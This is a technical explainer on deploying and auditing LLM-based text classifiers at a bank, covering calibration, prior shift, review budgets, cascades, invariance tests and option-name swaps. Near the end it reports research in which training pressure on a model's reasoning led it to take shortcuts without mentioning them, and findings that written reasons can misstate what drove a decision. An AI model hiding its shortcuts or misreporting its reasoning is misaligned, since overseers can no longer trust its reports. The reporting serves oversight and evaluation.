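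Small differences in ECE mean little. When Iqbal and colleagues resampled their test sets without changing the mix of classes, ECE rose by 0.05 to 1.4 points.

### Temperature scaling

If a model is overconfident by a fairly consistent amount, the bank can correct its probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every option's score by the same number, T, before the softmax:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / (exp(z₁/T) + … + exp(zₙ/T))

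In the earlier example, scores of 4 for "complaint" and 2 for "other" gave "complaint" a probability of 0.88. With T = 2, the scores become 2 and 1, and the probability falls to 0.73. A T below 1 raises confidence, so with T = 0.5 the probability rises to 0.98. The bank chooses the T that gives the correct labels in a labelled sample the highest overall probability. If an API returns only probabilities, the bank can use their logarithms in place of the scores.

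Temperature scaling never changes which label comes first. With two options, it doesn't change the order of the messages by confidence either, so a confident error still ranks above every correct answer it outranked before. It also can't correct a probability of zero. Jev rounds its probabilities to two decimals, and in Iqbal and colleagues' tests it gave the correct option a probability of exactly zero on 0.4% to 7% of items, depending on the dataset.

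A temperature fitted on one task may be wrong for another. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) used Jev to judge answers written by other models. The best temperatures for three benchmarks were 0.65, 2.15 and 4.45, so Jev was underconfident on the first and overconfident on the other two. On new items, the fitted temperature improved the probabilities for one benchmark and made them slightly worse for the other two, which had only 64 and 32 pairs of answers for fitting.

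### Where the confidence comes from

The bank can ask a text-writing model to state how sure it is. The model generates that number like any other text, so the number may not match the probabilities the model assigns to the labels, though it can still be accurate. In *Calibrated Decisions at Scale*, Rafe and Das (2026) had three models answer yes-or-no questions about 400 crash reports by Texas police officers and compared the answers with human labels.

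| Model | Source of the probability | F1 | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Number written by the model | 0.967 | 0.028 |
| Jev | Option probabilities | 0.908 | 0.023 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Number written by the model | 0.885 | 0.003 |

Two of the three models gave their confidence as a written number, and these two had the best and the worst calibration, so this method did not ensure good calibration. Higher accuracy did not ensure it either, since the best-calibrated model had the lowest F1. A buyer therefore has to measure calibration for each model.

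Option probabilities come with the decision and need no extra text, but they depend on which options the caller lists. Iqbal and colleagues found that when an earlier sorting step had removed the correct label, the generative models were still 70% to 84% confident in one of the remaining labels, compared with 42% to 51% for DeBERTa, the trained encoder. The probabilities also depend on the form of the question. When Li and colleagues put the same 48 cases to Jev as a choice between labels and as a yes-or-no statement, its probabilities differed by 0.055 on average. A bank that changes the type of question should therefore set its thresholds again.

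The third option is to run the classifier several times on the same text and see how often it gives the same answer. This multiplies the cost, and a model can make the same mistake every time. Across four runs on each dataset Iqbal and colleagues used, Jev gave the same answer for at least 96.4% of the texts. One of those datasets covered hate speech, where more than 40% of Jev's answers that passed a confidence threshold were wrong.

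Repeated runs can reveal more if the order of the options changes between them. Li and colleagues swapped the order of the answers in 1,850 pairs. Jev changed its verdict on 46% of the pairs for which its confidence was below 0.6, but on only 3 of the 1,293 for which it was at least 0.9, so reordering mostly identified pairs that Jev's probabilities already marked as uncertain. For Gemini 3 Flash, 64% of the changed verdicts had a stated confidence of at least 0.9. Averaging the two orders raised the AUROC of the open model Qwen3.5 from 0.69 to 0.83 but left Jev's almost unchanged at 0.86, so the extra run is most useful for models that change high-confidence answers.

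### When complaints become more common

A calibrated classifier can become miscalibrated when the mix of messages changes, even if each kind of message is written the same way as before. For example, complaints might make up 10% of the mail when the bank sets its thresholds, then rise to 40% because of an outage.

The effect is easiest to calculate with odds, which are p / (1 − p). For example, the classifier might rate a message 90% likely not to be a complaint.

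- The stated odds against a complaint are 0.9 / 0.1 = 9.
- For a message picked at random, the odds against a complaint were also 9 before the outage, and are now 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5.
- The odds for every message therefore have to be multiplied by 1.5 / 9, or 1/6.
- The new odds for this message are 9 × 1/6 = 1.5, which is a probability of 60%.

If a bank accepts messages that the classifier still scores as 90% likely not to be complaints, 40% of the messages with that score would now be complaints. To accept only messages that are at least 90% likely not to be complaints, the bank would have to raise its threshold to 98.2%. The classifier also scores suspected complaints too low. A message it rates 60% likely to be a complaint is now 90% likely to be one, so reviewers may spend time on cases that no longer need review.

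The correction requires the old and new proportions. For a trained classifier, the old proportions come from the training data. A prompted classifier has no training data for the task, so Iqbal and colleagues estimated both sets of proportions without labels. They used the average of the classifier's predictions on earlier texts as the old proportions. To estimate the new ones, they corrected the probabilities with a first guess, averaged the results to get a better guess, and repeated this until the estimate settled.

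They then resampled five datasets to change the class proportions, and tested Jev and a DeBERTa model trained on all the available labels. On 50 moderate shifts chosen in advance, financial sentiment was the only dataset where Jev's ECE rose significantly more than DeBERTa's, by 1.7 points. Jev's error rate among accepted answers on that dataset also rose by 2.5 points more than DeBERTa's. Over 2,000 simulated shifts, the average difference in ECE was 0.4 points on financial sentiment and no more than one point on any other dataset.

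The two models' error rates differed far more before any shift. With a threshold that accepted about 80% of the financial texts, 20.5% of Jev's accepted answers were wrong, compared with 7.9% of DeBERTa's. The average moderate shift raised Jev's error rate only to 20.9%. But the bank's outage would be a single shift and could be much worse than average. One simulated shift raised Jev's error rate among accepted hate-speech answers by 22 percentage points.

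Recalibration with labelled data reduced ECE much more than the label-free correction did. On hate speech, the label-free method reduced Jev's average ECE under shift from 0.271 to 0.254. Fitting a temperature and a separate adjustment for each class on 1,921 labelled texts, then correcting for the new proportions, reduced it to 0.071. Most of that improvement came from fixing errors that existed before the shift.

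These simulations changed only the proportions. In a real outage, customers would probably also write about things the classifier had rarely seen, and adjusting the odds wouldn't correct for that. The bank would need to label some of the new messages.

### How much people have to read

Rafe and Das calculated how much human review a classifier needs. Texas police write more than half a million crash narratives a year, and the accompanying forms omit many details. Jev answered 27 questions about each of 195,857 narratives, including whether someone had been driving the wrong way or had fallen asleep. This cost $30.22 in total. Three trained coders labelled the 400 test narratives without seeing Jev's answers.

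Jev's probabilities were too high to produce accurate counts. Across the 16 yes-or-no questions, they averaged 4.8%, while the true share, based on the human labels, was 2.7%. An agency that added up the probabilities would overcount by about 80%. Rounding explains part of the excess, because Jev almost never gave a probability below 0.01 on these questions. For example, only about 0.2% of the narratives mentioned a pregnancy, but Jev's average probability for that question was 1.2%.

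Temperature scaling can't fix this, because it always leaves a probability of 0.5 where it is. Rafe and Das used Platt scaling, which also shifts every score. For all questions together, the fitted correction was

new log-odds = −0.82 + 1.63 × old log-odds

Platt scaling turns a confidence score of 0.5 into 0.31, 0.9 into 0.94 and 0.01 into about 0.0002. On narratives not used for fitting, it reduced expected calibration error from 0.023 to 0.007. Each coder spent about 3.4 hours on the labels. However, five of the 16 questions had fewer than 20 positive labels, too few to fit a separate correction for each.

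The next step was to decide how many flagged narratives people should read. An overall error rate is not very informative for events this rare, so Rafe and Das define a review budget, which is the share of flagged records that people must read for at least 90% of the flags accepted without reading to be correct. The table shows some of their results.

| Question | Precision | Recall | Flags people must read |
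|---|---|---|---|
| Was alcohol involved? | 0.88 | 1.00 | 5% |
| Did someone have a medical episode? | 0.78 | 0.91 | 14% |
| Was someone driving the wrong way? | 0.42 | 0.68 | 72% |
| Did a vehicle have a defect? | 0.96 | 0.54 | 0% |
| All 16 questions pooled | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.8% |

The pooled budget of 0.8% would badly mislead anyone planning staffing for a single question. Jev would flag about 8,000 narratives a year for wrong-way driving, and people would have to read about 5,700 of them. The figures also leave out cases where the coders disagreed or were unsure. If Jev were wrong on all of these, the pooled budget would rise to 6.9%.

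The choice of reference labels can matter even more. When Rafe and Das used the boxes ticked on the police forms instead of the human labels, people had to read every flag for eight of the nine questions that could be compared. The forms often omit facts that the narrative states, so correct flags look like false alarms.

Vehicle defects need no review under this definition, because nearly all the flags are correct. But Jev flagged only 54% of the narratives that mention a defect. It would miss about 10,000 of these narratives a year, by a rough estimate from 32 positive labels, and people who read only flagged records would not see them.

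### Passing doubtful cases to a stronger model

Human review is expensive, so many systems send uncertain cases to a stronger model first. Li and colleagues tested such a cascade on the task of picking the better of two answers. Jev judged each pair in both orders. If its average confidence was at least 0.9, the system kept its verdict. Otherwise, GPT-6 Astra judged the pair without being given Jev's answer.

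| Test pairs | Jev alone | Cascade | GPT-6 alone | Sent to GPT-6 | Cost relative to GPT-6 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench (1,340) | 92.8% | 93.7% | 92.4% | 25% | 27% |
| JudgeBench (270) | 81.3% | 92.2% | 93.0% | 65% | 67% |
| Both (1,610) | 90.9% | 93.4% | 92.5% | 32% | 41% |

In an earlier version of the paper, with 510 pairs, the cascade scored 92.5% at 57% of the cost of GPT-6 alone, which scored 93.1%. The combined result depends heavily on the mix of pairs. RewardBench contains mostly ordinary preferences, for which Jev is about as good as GPT-6, while JudgeBench tests reasoning, mathematics and code. In a live test on 570 pairs from two new, harder sets, the cascade matched GPT-6's accuracy of 90.2% but still cost about three-quarters as much.

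A threshold chosen on too few examples can fail. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the second model, Li and colleagues' selection rule picked a threshold of 0.7, which lowered accuracy on JudgeBench by 4.8 points. Only 32 of the 96 pairs used to choose it came from that benchmark. Jev's confidence was also less reliable when the wrong answer was more elaborately written. When its confidence was between 0.90 and 0.95, Jev was wrong on 26 of 151 such pairs, compared with 7 of 136 pairs where both answers had the same style.

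The two models also have to make different mistakes. A cascade gives the same answers as the stronger model except on the cases the first model keeps, so

cascade accuracy − stronger model's accuracy = share of cases kept where only the first model is right − share of cases kept where only the stronger model is right

On the full set of 350 JudgeBench pairs, Jev made 75 errors and GPT-6 made 24. Both models were wrong on 15 pairs, so a system that chose between their answers would get those 15 wrong however well it chose. GPT-6 could correct the other 60 of Jev's errors, and Jev could correct the other 9 of GPT-6's.

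Shared errors were much more common in the study of graders that Tang and Zheng cite. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared Jev with three cheap language models at rating essays, conversations and answers against written criteria. For Jev's 12 most confident errors in each of seven datasets, the language models gave the same wrong answer as Jev in 242 of 252 verdicts, or 96%. The figure would have been about 50% if their errors had been independent of Jev's, based on how often the language models gave the same wrong rating to other items with the same criterion and human label. For Perplexity's Decider, another decision model, the corresponding figures were 86.5% and 48%.

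As a result, cascades saved money but added little accuracy. No cascade from Jev to one of the three cheap models beat the best single model by more than 2.7 points, even with thresholds chosen using the correct answers. On most datasets, though, a cascade could match the best of those three for less than half its cost. More expensive models from the same three vendors repeated almost as many of Jev's errors.

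Some of these errors may reflect disputed labels. On the datasets with several human raters, 62 of Jev's 72 most confident errors were on items the raters disagreed about.

The two studies' results differ partly because of their tasks. A stronger model can find a mistake in a proof by working through it, but it can't work out a rating convention that nobody wrote down. The bank's borderline complaints are probably more like the rating task. Before paying for another model, the bank should run it on the test set and count how many of the first model's errors it corrects, especially those the first model made with high confidence. If it corrects few, uncertain messages should go straight to someone who knows how the bank applies its rule.

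### Errors that never reach a reviewer

On the bank's test set, 20 complaints had a probability below 0.01. With thresholds at 0.1 and 0.8, they go to the ordinary queue, and neither a second model nor a human reviewer checks them. Lowering the 0.1 threshold enough to catch them would send nearly all the mail to people.

The bank can instead check a random sample of these messages, of which there are about 4,500 a day. If 0.22% of them are complaints, as on the test set, reading 50 a day would find one about every nine days. That is too few to measure the error rate precisely, but enough to reveal a serious failure. For example, if a new kind of complaint appeared that the classifier did not recognise, and the share of complaints in this group rose to 2%, the sample would contain about seven a week instead of fewer than one.

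False alarms need less checking, because the complaints team reads every message it receives and will notice those that don't belong. Staff handling the ordinary queue will also come across some missed complaints. A simple way to report these would help, but the bank couldn't calculate an error rate from the reports, because it wouldn't know how many missed complaints went unreported.

With the random checks, people would read about 400 messages a day. At one minute each, that is nearly seven hours of work.

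### Reviewers who see the model's answer

Human reviewers may also repeat the model's mistakes because they can see its label. In the New York experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, seeing GPT-4's suggestions moved people's labels much closer to the model's. Review queues are exposed to the same effect because they consist mostly of ambiguous cases, where a suggested answer is likely to have the most influence.

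Suppose 100 messages reach a reviewer and the model has labeled 60 of them correctly. A reviewer who is right 90% of the time, whatever the model's label, will label 90 correctly. If the reviewer instead accepts the model's label without much thought for half the messages and judges the other half properly, 30 of the first 50 and 45 of the second will be correct, or 75 in total.

The independent reviewer agrees with the model on 58 messages (54 that both get right and 4 that both get wrong), while the deferential one agrees on 79. A manager who saw agreement rise from 58% to 79% in the bank's records might conclude that the model had improved and that fewer messages needed review.

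The simplest protection is to hide the model's label and confidence until the reviewer has recorded a decision. Rafe and Das's coders worked this way. Li and colleagues likewise hid the first model's verdict from their second model. They point out that showing it would give the second model more information but make its errors depend on the first model's. The bank should also mix the randomly chosen confident cases into the same queue without marking them. Otherwise reviewers will know that these cases had high confidence scores and may read them less carefully.

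If the bank thinks reviewers need to see the label, for example to work faster, it can measure how much they defer to the model. It can hide the label for a random tenth of the queue and compare how often reviewers disagree with the model in each part. In the example above, the reviewer would disagree with the model on 42% of messages with the label hidden but on only 21% with it visible.

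## Finding out what the classifier responds to

Reviewers can correct a wrong label, but the next similar message will probably get the same wrong label. To prevent this, the bank has to find out what the classifier responds to. If the classifier keeps filing polite complaints under "other mail", the cause might be the word "thanks", the layout of the policy prompt or the name of one of the options, and each needs a different fix.

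### What the bank can inspect

Linear models are the easiest classifiers to inspect. A linear model gives each word a weight and adds up the weights of the words in a message. Suppose the bank's model starts at −3, adds 2 for "refund" and 1.5 for "again", subtracts 0.5 for "thanks" and ignores all other words. "Refund me again" then scores 0.5, which the logistic function, 1 / (1 + exp(−score)), turns into a 62% probability of a complaint. With "thanks" at the end, the probability falls to 50%. Anyone can check this calculation and see where the model goes wrong. For example, "The shop won't refund me again" also scores 0.5, because the model ignores the words that show the message is about the shop rather than the bank.

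A fine-tuned encoder can learn that difference, but nobody can read the rule in its tens or hundreds of millions of weights, because no single weight stands for a word or a rule. The bank can use the weights to calculate how much the score would move if each word changed slightly, which gives it a list of influential words. The list might show that "shop" mattered, but not how. A bank that switches from its own encoder to a prompted model is therefore replacing one opaque network with another.

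The prompted model may be an open one, whose weights anyone can download, or a hosted one, which runs on the vendor's computers.

| What the bank can examine | Linear model | Fine-tuned encoder | Open general model | Hosted general model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes, and they are readable | Yes, but they are not readable | Yes, but they are not readable | No |
| Labelled examples behind the rule | Yes | Yes | None for this task | None for this task |
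| General training data | None used | Sometimes | Seldom | Seldom |
| Calculations inside the model for one message | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only the outputs the vendor returns |
| Written rule the model receives | None | None | Yes | Yes, apart from any instructions the vendor adds |
| Effect of changing the input | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Without the weights, the bank can't directly calculate which words a score depends on, so it has to estimate this by sending many altered copies of a message. It also can't search the network for the source of a mistake, or see how much probability went to words outside its list of options.

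Without the training data, the bank can't look for the examples that led to a mistake or check whether the vendor trained the model on a test's questions. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) tested Jev on 60 medical research questions, 19 of which came from a public test suite that TypeSafe might have used to evaluate or tune the model. They could only report the results for those 19 separately. Most developers of open models also withhold their training data, so choosing an open model solves only part of this problem.

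### Invariance tests

The bank can still change the input and watch the output, whatever kind of model it uses. In an invariance test, it takes a set of real messages, makes a change that should not matter, and measures the flip rate, which is the share of decisions that change. The messages don't need labels, because the test compares the classifier's decisions before and after the change. At Jev's price, rerunning 1,000 messages of 2,000 tokens each costs about 8 cents. With that many messages, the bank would measure a flip rate of 5% to within about 1.4 percentage points.

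| Change | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Replace the customer's name | The same label |
| Put the policy in bullet points instead of paragraphs | The same label |
| List the options in another order | The same label |
| Rename the options but keep their definitions | The option with the same definition |
| Ask whether the message is *not* a complaint | The opposite probability, such as 30% instead of 70% |
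| Delete the sentence in which the customer alleges a mistake | A different label |

The last row is there because a classifier that labelled every message "other" would pass most of these tests. The bank should test some changes that ought to affect the label as well as many that ought not to. It should also send the unchanged messages twice, since a hosted model's output can vary a little from run to run. Irrelevant or hostile text in a message can also change the label, so the bank should test messages with such text added.

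A flipped decision shows that the classifier is responding to something it should ignore. It doesn't show which answer was right, so someone still has to read the messages whose classification changed. The tests also cover only the changes somebody thought of.

### When an option's name contradicts its definition

Developers usually give a decision model a short name and a longer definition for each option. The two normally agree, so you can't tell from a correct answer which one the model relied on. In *Type-Safe Is Not Error-Free*, Sun, Shi and colleagues (2026) separated the effects of the two by swapping the definitions between the names and leaving everything else the same.

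One task was to decide whether a person should look at the log of an AI agent's work, by judging the statement "This trace requires human review."

| Option name | Original definition | Definition after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| no | No human attention is warranted. | A human should inspect this run. |
| yes | A human should inspect this run. | No human attention is warranted. |

If the log shows a failure that someone should investigate, the right answer is "yes" before the definitions are swapped and "no" afterwards, because "no" now comes with the definition that asks for an inspection. The model receives the new definitions in full. If it returns "yes" both times, it has chosen opposite definitions for the same log, and Sun and colleagues count this as a flip.

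They ran this test on 1,200 yes-or-no decisions, 300 each about invoices, agent logs, security alerts and customer-service conversations. The table shows some of the results for Laya, an open decision model built on an encoder. Balanced accuracy is the average of accuracy on true cases and accuracy on all others. AUC, also called AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen true case scores higher than a randomly chosen other case.

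| Option names | Decisions flipped | Balanced accuracy, before → after | AUC, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes / no | 76.9% | 87.2% → 28.4% | 93.8% → 23.2% |
| true / false | 49.7% | 90.1% → 48.6% | 96.2% → 57.7% |
| positive / negative | 48.3% | 75.3% → 67.3% | 82.6% → 75.8% |
| 0 / 1 | 6.5% | 83.7% → 83.2% | 94.2% → 92.4% |
| A / B | 6.0% | 84.2% → 82.2% | 94.2% → 94.1% |

Laya returned one of the two permitted options every time. Software that checks only whether the output is valid would have found no errors in these runs.

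The neutral names show that the swap itself did little harm. Random strings such as "xg6a6" and "e97ce" also had a low flip rate, averaging 6.9% over 15 pairs, so unfamiliar names didn't confuse the model. The problem was names with opposite everyday meanings. Laya had produced "yes", "no", "true" and "false" during its training, and the flip rate for these pairs was 16 percentage points higher than for the other opposites.

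The size of the effect also depended on the task. With "yes" and "no", the flip rate was 57% for customer-service conversations and 93% for invoices. A bank therefore can't rely on a flip rate from another organisation's task.

This test is harsh because someone who skimmed the swapped question might also answer "yes", since the log does require human review. Few developers would write such a question on purpose, but milder conflicts are common. The bank's definition of a complaint includes polite messages that report a mistake, while the everyday word suggests an unhappy customer. If the classifier keeps missing polite complaints, the bank could rename the option and see which classifications change.

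### Why a threshold can't repair a reversed ranking

When a classifier makes too many errors of one kind, the usual remedy is to move its threshold. This works only if the cases that should be flagged tend to score higher than the others. Suppose a log that needs review scores 0.3 and one that doesn't scores 0.8. A threshold of 0.5 flags only the second log, and any threshold low enough to flag the first flags both.

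After the swap, Laya's scores put about 77% of such pairs in the wrong order. Temperature scaling wouldn't help, because with two options it leaves the order unchanged. Reversing all the scores would raise the AUC to about 77%, but the bank would first have to discover that the ranking was reversed. The same correction would ruin the results for every question whose names and definitions agree.

A classifier can have a high flip rate and still keep most of its ranking. With "positive" and "negative", nearly half of Laya's decisions flipped, but its AUC fell by only 7 points, so a new threshold might recover some of the lost accuracy.

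### The same test on other models

Jev was less affected than Laya, but 32.5% of its decisions flipped with "yes" and "no", compared with 2.1% with "0" and "1". At most 1.3% changed between two identical runs. Jev's AUC fell from 81.5% to 58.1%, so its ranking after the swap was little better than chance. With "positive" and "negative", its flip rate was 4.2%.

Open-Jev, another open model, flipped 19.5% of its decisions when the labels "yes" and "no" were swapped. This doesn't necessarily make it more reliable, because a model that tends to pick the same definition whatever the input will also have a low flip rate, and Open-Jev's balanced accuracy was only about 60% before the swap.

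Sun and colleagues had access to the weights of the two open models, so they could look for a cause there. Laya takes each option's score from a single marker at that option. Open-Jev averages over all the words in the option, so a one-word name is averaged with a much longer definition. That could explain why "yes" and "no" affected Laya more, but the researchers haven't tested the explanation on other designs. They could see only Jev's probabilities, so they couldn't compare its design.

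### Neutral names as a remedy

Sun and colleagues suggest using neutral names and putting all the meaning in the definitions. In their two-option tests, this lowered accuracy only slightly before the swap. Laya's balanced accuracy was 83.7% with "0" and "1" and 87.2% with "yes" and "no", and Jev's hardly changed. Whoever trains the model could also randomise the option names during training, so that the model has to learn from the definitions. The paper proposes both remedies but doesn't evaluate either.

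Neutral names lowered accuracy when there were more options. On 683 questions with 3 to 16 options, replacing the original names with letters changed 52.4% of Laya's decisions and cut its accuracy from 56.4% to 27.8%. Accuracy was about as low with numbered names. Moving each original name to the next definition changed 79.7% of the decisions and cut accuracy to 15.5%.

One of these questions asked for the number a short program would store. The correct answer was 0.

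| Definition (paraphrased) | Original name | Probability | Name after the move | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The program stores 5 | 5 | 19.4% | −3 | 18.3% |
| The program stores −3 | −3 | 15.6% | −17 | 20.5% |
| The program stores −17 | −17 | 14.5% | 0 | 41.2% |
| The program stores 0 | 0 | 50.4% | 5 | 19.9% |

Laya gave the highest probability to the option named 0 both times, even when its definition stated that the result was −17.

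Laya was right on only 56.4% of these questions to begin with, so the exact size of the loss may not carry over to better models. Still, the result is a good reason to test before renaming all the options as letters. A bank that sorts mail among 12 departments should probably keep descriptive names and make sure they match the definitions. It can then compare the accuracy of both versions on its test set.

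### Format, wording and order

The layout of the policy prompt can also change decisions. Palla and colleagues tested this on 2,115 playlist requests written by users of a music platform. They had GPT-4o-mini judge whether each request broke a rule on subjects such as hate or self-harm, and used constrained decoding to keep its answers within the permitted categories.

The researchers wrote several versions of the policy with nearly the same meaning. One had different punctuation, one used sections and bullet points, and others were shorter, longer or easier for human annotators to read. The structured version had the highest accuracy and the long one the lowest. The results also changed when the same policy was put in plain text or in one of three common formats for structured data (XML, YAML or JSON).

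The version with different punctuation was right 78.90% of the time and the concise version 78.97%, averaged over five runs, a difference easily explained by chance. Yet the two versions labeled some requests differently. Researchers call this kind of disagreement between equally accurate classifiers predictive multiplicity.

Two prompts with equal accuracy can still disagree on many messages. If both are right 79% of the time, they might agree on every message, or they might disagree on as many as 42% if they never make a mistake on the same message. The bank would see the same score in either case, but in the second, changing a comma in the prompt would send many customers' messages to a different team. Some of the changes Palla and colleagues saw may have been run-to-run variation, so a bank that repeats the test should compare the changes it finds with those between repeated runs of the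 same prompt.

Palla and colleagues recommend testing a policy in several plausible formats and reporting the range of results. The bank can also use the messages whose labels change to improve its rule. If a new format changes a message's label from "complaint" to "other", the message is probably close to the boundary, and the complaints team can check whether the policy covers it.

Models vary a good deal in their sensitivity to the order of the options. In the earlier experiment with pairs of answers, Jev rarely changed a confident verdict when the order changed. Sun and colleagues cite an independent test in which Laya had a flip rate of 43.3% when the options were reordered. In their own tests with two neutral names, where the swap amounts to reordering the definitions, Laya's flip rate was about 6%. The number of options or the type of question may explain the difference, so the bank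 should test the effect of order with the options it plans to use.

### Whether the probabilities fit together

If a message is 70% likely to be a complaint, it is 30% likely not to be one. But a model asked for the two probabilities separately may give answers that don't add up to 100%. Good calibration on one of the questions doesn't rule this out, because calibration is measured without comparing the two answers about the same message.

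Li, He and Li tested this on 160 items, each with three possible labels, exactly one of which was correct. In 100 of them, the task was to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The other 60 were medical research questions whose answer could be yes, no or inconclusive. For each label, the researchers asked whether it applied, whether it did *not* apply, and whether one of the other two applied. They also asked, once per item, which of the three labels applied. This gave ten questions per item and 480 pairs of a statement and its negation in total.

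They gave the same questions to Jev and to Qwen3.8-27B, an open language model, and read Qwen's probabilities in two ways. One was the probability of "yes" as the first token of the answer, and the other was a number Qwen wrote. The table shows how far the two probabilities in each pair were, on average, from summing to 1, and how often a model accepted or rejected both statements.

| System | Average distance from 1 | "Yes" to both | "No" to both |
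|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.064 | 31 | 1 |
| Qwen, written number | 0.122 | 47 | 10 |
| Qwen, first token | 0.293 | 4 | 196 |

Using Qwen's first-token probabilities meant rejecting both a statement and its negation in 41% of the pairs. For example, the average probability was 0.11 that one sentence followed from the other and 0.42 that it did not, though the two should add up to 1. The numbers that the same model wrote out had much smaller errors on average, and tended to be too high instead of too low. Much of the inconsistency therefore comes from how the software reads the model's answer.

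Jev's inconsistencies were smaller, but still about five times larger than its repeat noise would produce, and they were concentrated in uncertain cases. The sum was off by an average of 0.142 when Jev gave a label a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, but by only 0.018 when the probability was at most 0.1 or at least 0.9. A bank may therefore route an uncertain message differently depending on whether it asks "Is this a complaint?" or "Is this something other than a complaint?"

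The errors add up when there are more than two options. Jev's separate probabilities for the three labels summed to 1.14 on average, and their sum exceeded 1 on 159 of the 160 items. Suppose the bank asks separately whether each message belongs with complaints, cards or loans, and adds up the probabilities to plan its staffing. With the same excess, it would plan for 5,700 messages a day when 5,000 arrive. A single Choice question avoids this because its probabilities always add up to 1.

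Li, He and Li advise against mixing probabilities from different question forms in one decision rule. Jev's probabilities for the same label differed by 0.09 on average between the yes-or-no question and the Choice question.

Some of this inconsistency may be ordinary sensitivity to wording. "Not X" and "either Y or Z" describe the same event here, but Jev's probabilities for them differed by 0.06 on average, about as much as the error for negation. Since Jev's design is not public, the researchers couldn't trace the cause. Consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy, because a model that always gave each of the three labels a probability of one third would pass every check. But the test needs no human labels, and all the study's requests to Jev cost less than 8 cents.

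### Written reasons

A model that generates text can also give a reason for its label. It might write that a message is a complaint because the customer reports a double charge. Even if the reason is true of the message and fits the policy, it may not be what caused the label.

If the model writes the label before the reason, the reason can't have caused the label, and the model is only writing text that fits it. If the reasoning comes first, as with OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, it can influence the label, but something else in the message may have influenced both. The Veterans Affairs tool, for example, often gave the reason that staff could do the work, though it had no information about the staff.

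He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *IDEA*, tested whether a model can ignore a factor when told to. They changed one factor in a case, such as an applicant's credit history, and measured how much the model's probability changed. Then they repeated this with an instruction to ignore the factor. If the model had followed the instruction, changing the factor would no longer have affected the probability.

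The experiments used three sizes of the open model Qwen-3 and 300 cases from three reasoning datasets. The instruction removed only 6% to 43% of the factor's effect, depending on the model and the method of obtaining the probability. When the model reasoned step by step, the instruction still removed only 12% to 36% of the effect.

Suppose the bank's classifier gives long-standing customers a probability of complaint that is 10 points higher than for new ones. If an instruction to ignore the length of the relationship worked as it did in these tests, a gap of 5.7 to 9.4 points would remain. If the model then wrote that it had ignored the length of the relationship, that would be false. He and colleagues didn't compare the models' reasons with the measured effects, and newer or larger models may follow such instructions better. The bank can still use their method to check, by changing the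 length of the relationship and looking at the labels.

Training can also weaken the link between what a model writes and what it does. Google estimated this effect from a training run that put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with shortcuts (ways to score well without doing the task properly) became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of shortcut solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

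Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was taking fewer shortcuts. In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden during training, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start, which suggests that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the change. The run with this pressure was small and not part of any production model.

The vendor trained the model behind the bank's prompted classifier, and the bank usually can't find out whether that training rewarded acceptable-sounding reasons. The bank could also cause a milder version of this problem itself by trying 20 prompts and keeping the one that produces the most sensible reasons. This may select for good writing without improving the decisions.

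The model's written reasons are still useful for suggesting what to test. If the model cites a double charge, the bank can delete the sentence that mentions it and classify the message again. If the label changes, the sentence mattered. If it doesn't, the reason may be false, or the message may contain a second allegation that was enough by itself. Deleting both allegations would help distinguish these two explanations.

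### Extracted factors and a readable formula

The bank can avoid relying on the model's explanation of its decision by having the model only answer questions about the message. A formula that people can read then turns the answers into a probability. This works like the linear model above, with statements about the message in place of words.

Suppose the formula starts at −3, then adds 4 if the message alleges a mistake by the bank and 1 if it asks for a correction. A message that does both scores 2, which gives a probability of 88%, while one that only asks for a correction scores −2, or 12%. If the complaints team decides that asking for a correction shouldn't count, it sets that weight to zero, and the first message's probability falls to 73%. The bank knows exactly how this edit changed the formula, whereas it couldn't know exactly what adding a sentence to a prompt had changed.

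IDEA, the system that He and colleagues built, obtains such a formula from a language model without labelled examples:

1. The model describes 20 situations that would lead to a given outcome, and the system condenses these into yes-or-no factors.
2. The model rates up to 256 combinations of factors on a seven-step scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely".
3. A statistical procedure estimates a number for each of the seven phrases and a weight for each factor. It repeats the two estimates in turn until they settle.
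4. For a new case, the model determines which factors are present, absent or unknown. The system fills in the unknown ones 50 times with plausible values and averages the results.

The formula also has weights for pairs of factors, since two facts together can mean more or less than their sum:

P(yes) = σ(α + Σ βⱼfⱼ + Σ γᵢⱼfᵢfⱼ)

Here σ is the logistic function, each f is 1 if the factor is present and 0 if it isn't, α is the starting value, each β is the weight of one factor, and each γ is the weight of a pair of factors.

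He and colleagues tested IDEA on loan decisions, stock movements and three kinds of everyday reasoning. The table shows average accuracy over the five datasets.

| Model | Prompted directly | With IDEA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-4B | 71.4% | 71.6% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 71.7% | 73.2% |
| Qwen-3-32B | 73.2% | 78.6% |

With the largest model, IDEA slightly outperformed GPT-5.2, which scored 77.9% with step-by-step reasoning. The smallest model barely improved, while the largest improved mostly in accuracy on stock movements (from 58.8% to 69.3%) and loan decisions (from 63.0% to 68.9%).

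The pair weights make the formula harder to read. Eight factors form 28 pairs, so a reviewer might have to consider 36 weights and a starting value. Removing the pair weights leaves a clearer, purely additive formula, but on these tasks it reduced the largest model's accuracy to 71.0%, below direct prompting.

Experts corrected mistakes more easily when they could change the formula. In a user study, their edits fixed 38% of IDEA's errors, while the same feedback given in words fixed 12% of the errors made by a model that reasoned step by step. Setting a factor's weights to zero also removed its effect on the formula completely, whereas a written instruction had removed less than half of it.

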